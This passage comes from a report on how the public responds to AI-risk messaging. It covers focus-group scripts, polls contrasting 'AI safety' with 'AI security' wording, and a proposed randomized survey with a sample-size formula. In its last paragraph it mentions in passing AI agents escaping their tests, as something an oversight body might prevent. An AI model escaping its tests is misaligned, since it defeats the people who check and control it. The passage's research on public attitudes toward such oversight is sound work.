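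This makes sense, because a conservative who distrusts technology executives has little reason to believe their predictions but doesn't have to trust them to believe that a break-in has already happened. Trippenbach and colleagues had made a related point about nuclear weapons, that campaigners in 1983 were addressing people who could remember bombed cities. Their test took place nine months before the break-in, so existential risk might do better if the test were repeated.

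But two rounds of focus groups can't prove that the story made the difference, because participants weren't randomly assigned to a script and other parts of the script changed too. In the second version, the speaker admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the complaint that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular one that it is "dehumanizing". Engagious, which was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules, didn't publish group sizes or dial scores, or name a sponsor. Focus groups are good for finding out why an argument fails, as this one did with the executives, but they can't show how many voters would react the same way or whether anyone still felt horrified a week later.

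Even in the first round, participants supported the six policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people that catastrophe is a danger to win support for rules to prevent it.

### "AI safety" against "AI security"

No published experiment appears to have swapped only the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" and kept everything else the same, so there is no direct evidence of how differently the public interprets them.

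Existing polls come close without answering the question. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely American voters about several proposals in June:

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The "security" proposal had 12 points less support, with most of the difference among Democrats, but the word may not be the reason because the proposals themselves differ. Under the "security" proposal, according to the full questionnaire (AI Policy Institute, 2026), government experts would work with companies to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Some voters may have objected to the government's role or to the cooperation with companies. The same people also answered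 both questions, rather than being randomly assigned to see one word or the other. The report is plainly meant to encourage regulation, though that affects which questions the institute asked more than the gap between these two.

Gallup's question can't separate the effect of "safety" from that of "security" either, because it uses both words in one phrase. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of American adults want the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly as a result. A respondent who cares only about data security, such as preventing password theft, could agree.

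Safe to Say, a newsletter for people who communicate about AI, advises against the label "AI safety" on the grounds that it is becoming partisan. The newsletter tests its recommendations on simulated audiences. Support for safety testing is identical among Democrats and Republicans, which gives no sign of a divide, at least when the word describes a test. The newsletter also reports that changing "ban" to "standards" moved support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. It presents this as the effect of one word, but a ban and a standard are different policies, so people had good reason to answer differently.

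A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could describe a public body that examines advanced AI models, call it the AI Safety Institute for half the participants and the AI Security Institute for the rest, and ask whether it deserves public money. The usual formula for the number of people needed is:

People in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the body under each name. Researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 2,500 altogether, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than four times that total.

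The researchers should also ask people what they think the body does. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes a similar survey, in which Americans each saw one of the terms "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" at random and said which applications used it. For the two institute names, researchers would ask whether the body checks hiring tools for bias, stops people from making weapons, or keeps AI agents from escaping their tests.
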